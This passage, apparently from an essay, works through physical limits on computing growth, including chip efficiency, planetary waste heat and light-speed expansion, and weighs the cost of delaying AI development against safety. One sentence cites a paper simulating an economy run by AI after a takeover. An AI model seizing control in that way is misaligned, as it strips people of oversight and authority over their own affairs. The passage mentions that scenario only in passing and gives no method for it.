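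A very long future is therefore possible, but mainly for a civilization that becomes extremely safe and can travel between stars. It would be odd for such a civilization to improve its computers only once every few trillion years. Heat death would be the main obstacle to human-level AI only if people learned to survive nearly every other threat but made almost no progress in computing.

### How long computing could keep doubling

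If progress is fast, people could build human-level AI long before any cosmic deadline. But computing cannot keep growing exponentially forever, and two well-known calculations show how soon physical limits would stop that growth.

Lloyd compared a computer of his day, which performed about 10^10 operations a second, with his ultimate laptop, which would perform about 10^50. Closing that gap of forty powers of ten would take 133 doublings, or 266 years at one doubling every two years (Lloyd gives 250). He thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last that long, because it depends on human ingenuity rather than a law of nature. He also noted that two more decades of doubling would bring computers to the scale of single atoms, with about 10^23 bits each, but more than two decades later no computer is close to that.

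Current figures give a similar answer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations a second and weighs on the order of a kilogram. If each floating-point operation takes 10^4 logical operations, Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10^46 floating-point operations a second. Reaching that from the H100 would take 105 doublings, or about 210 years at two years per doubling. Reaching his estimate for ordinary solid matter, 10^40 logical operations a second, would take about 140 years. The starting point makes little difference, since a chip ten times faster would save less than seven years.

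Krauss and Starkman based their limit on the energy of the universe instead of the speed of one computer. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilization. They do not show how they calculated the 600 years, but their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is about 2^399. A civilization that started with one bit and doubled every 18 months would reach it in about 600 years.

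Starting from the computing that already exists is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to January 2026. Running all the time, these chips would perform about 5 × 10^29 operations a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 and that the amount of new capacity now doubles every nine months.

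If total computing use also doubled every nine months, the largest budget, 10^116 floating-point operations at the horizon temperature, would last about 215 years. The room-temperature budget, 10^84 operations, would last about 135 years. If use doubled every two years instead, the two budgets would last about 570 and 360 years.

A factor of 10^32 in the budget therefore changes the date by only 80 years at the faster rate. With exponential growth, nearly all the computing happens at the end, and the last nine months would use as much energy as all the years before them.

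### Chips and waste heat

Exponential growth would run into other limits, such as the efficiency of chips, long before it used up the energy of the universe. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a chip could ever perform using CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present processors.

They considered three ways in which chips lose energy: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage from transistors that are not switching. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, and a very simple four-bit operation involves switching 30 to 3,000 transistors. Together, these ranges imply a limit of 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule from switching alone. Wires are a serious problem because making them thinner barely reduces the energy needed to charge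 each centimeter, and designers have made little progress on this in the last decade or two.

With all three losses included, Ho and colleagues' central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and if that rate continues, chips would reach this limit in the mid-2040s. The estimate could be wrong by a large factor, and it excludes reversible chips, which could in principle be more efficient. If conventional chips stop improving, computing can grow only by using more energy.

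On Earth, nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much a planet can tolerate. They balanced the heat a planet receives against the heat it radiates into space, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If the Earth absorbs an average of *F* watts of sunlight per square meter and technology adds *Q*, the temperature *T* rises by a fraction

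Δ*T*/*T* = (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1.

*F* is about 240 watts per square meter. Waste heat, *Q*, is now only about 0.04 watts per square meter, far less than the 2.7 that greenhouse gases add. But world energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800. If waste heat keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 20 watts per square meter in a little over 300 years and warm the planet by about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of this size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. In about 420 years the warming would reach 42 °C, enough for the planet to start losing its oceans.

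Slower growth would only delay this. Balbi and Lingam found that growth of about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Making machines efficient enough to cut waste heat to a tenth would gain only about 116 years at 2 percent growth. Balbi and Lingam offer their simple model as a rough guide, not a detailed climate forecast, but because growth is exponential, the dates depend little on the model's details.

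Solar power heats the planet less, because the Earth would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the panels absorb but the ground would have reflected. With perfectly dark panels, this is about 30 percent of the power they collect. But solar power is limited by the total sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 8,500 times present energy use. At 2 percent annual growth, energy use would reach that limit in about 460 years.

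AI could reach the heat limit much sooner if it kept growing at its present rate. According to The Decoder, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about a two-thousandth of all the power people use. Waste heat of 20 watts per square meter would total about 10^16 watts worldwide, a million times as much as those chips needed. With chips 200 times as efficient, AI computing could grow by a factor of 200 million. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take about 21 years. A tenfold error in either limit would change this by only two and a half years.

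Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become the main obstacle to AI within decades. The calculation supports that timing only if AI keeps growing at its present rate, and a shortage of money or power stations would probably slow it first. Zhu and Zhu do not calculate how much heat the Earth can take. They suggest moving data centers into space, where they would need large radiators. A flat panel at room temperature, radiating from both sides, would need to be about one square kilometer for each gigawatt of heat.

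None of these limits keeps machines below the human level. Repeating all of evolution's computing on chips 200 times as efficient as today's would take about 5 × 10^26 joules. A civilization using 10^16 watts could supply that energy in about 1,600 years without leaving the Earth.

### Expansion at the speed of light

A civilization could escape the Earth's heat limit by moving into space, but the speed of light would then limit how quickly it could reach new resources. After *t* years of expansion, it could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The volume of that sphere, and roughly the amount of matter in it, grows as *t*^3.

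Exponential growth always overtakes growth of this kind. After *t* years, the volume increases by at most 3/*t* of its size each year, which is 3 percent after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 1,000. Each doubling takes 26 percent as long as the expansion has already lasted. After a million years of expansion, the next doubling would take 260,000 years.

In practice, growth would be even slower because our galaxy is a thin disk. Once the sphere's diameter exceeds the disk's thickness, the number of stars inside it grows only as *t*^2.

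The table shows when energy use would reach each level of supply if it kept growing by 2 percent a year. The power figures are Ord's.

| Energy supply | Power in watts | Years until needed | Time for light to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 470 | Minutes |
| The Sun's entire output | 4 × 10^26 | 1,500 | Minutes |
| All starlight in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 2,800 | Tens of thousands of years |
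| All starlight in the reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 3,900 | Billions of years |

A civilization growing 2 percent a year would need the light of the whole galaxy after 2,800 years, but by then it could have traveled at most 2,800 light years. Growth at this rate must therefore end within about three thousand years, even with perfect technology.

Faster growth would end sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) simulates an economy run by AI after a takeover, with growth rates of 5 to 40 percent a year. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 630 years at the lowest rate and 90 years at the highest.

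The speed of light also makes Krauss and Starkman's 600-year limit far too high. Their limit includes energy from billions of light years away, but in 600 years a civilization could go out and bring back energy from at most 300 light years away.

These limits don't undermine Harris's argument, because it doesn't depend on exponential growth. They matter more for predictions of what happens after machines surpass people. Computing could grow rapidly for decades and perhaps centuries, but after that, growth would be slow or would have to come from better algorithms.

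### The cost of delay

Cosmic limits do bear on one decision people face now, whether to develop powerful technologies quickly or carefully. The expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach, so any delay leaves fewer that we could ever get to.

Ord estimates that loss from the size of the region that people could ever affect. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3/(16.5 billion), or about one part in 5 billion. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, so about three become unreachable each year.

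In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster wastes enough resources to support at least a hundred trillion human lives. But he argued that, for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, safety matters much more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

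Ord's figures support the same conclusion. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. Suppose that ten years of extra safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 17 to 16 percent. The chance of survival would rise from 83 to 84 percent, a relative gain of about 1.2 percent, while the reachable universe would shrink by two parts in a billion. The gain would be about six million times the loss.

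This argument depends on valuing people who may never exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today has no reason to mind losing uninhabited galaxies, but may mind a delay because about 60 million people, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive, die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would mean the deaths of almost 0.7 percent of the people who matter on this view, and would have to reduce the risk by a similar amount to be worthwhile. Bostrom accepted that speed matters much more on such a view.

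The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), arguing that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk less valuable unless the risk later falls. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive only five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century would raise the average to six, a gain of one century. Distant galaxies add almost nothing to that gain, because people would almost certainly die out before reaching them. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if humanity can become very safe and stay that way.

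Delay also has to improve safety to be worthwhile, since waiting is itself risky. Ord estimates that natural disasters alone pose an existential risk of about one in a million each year, which is 5,000 times the fraction of the universe that a year's delay puts out of reach. The galaxies lost by waiting are negligible in deciding how fast to develop AI. That decision depends on whether the extra time reduces the danger from AI enough to outweigh the added exposure to other risks and the loss of lives that AI could have saved.
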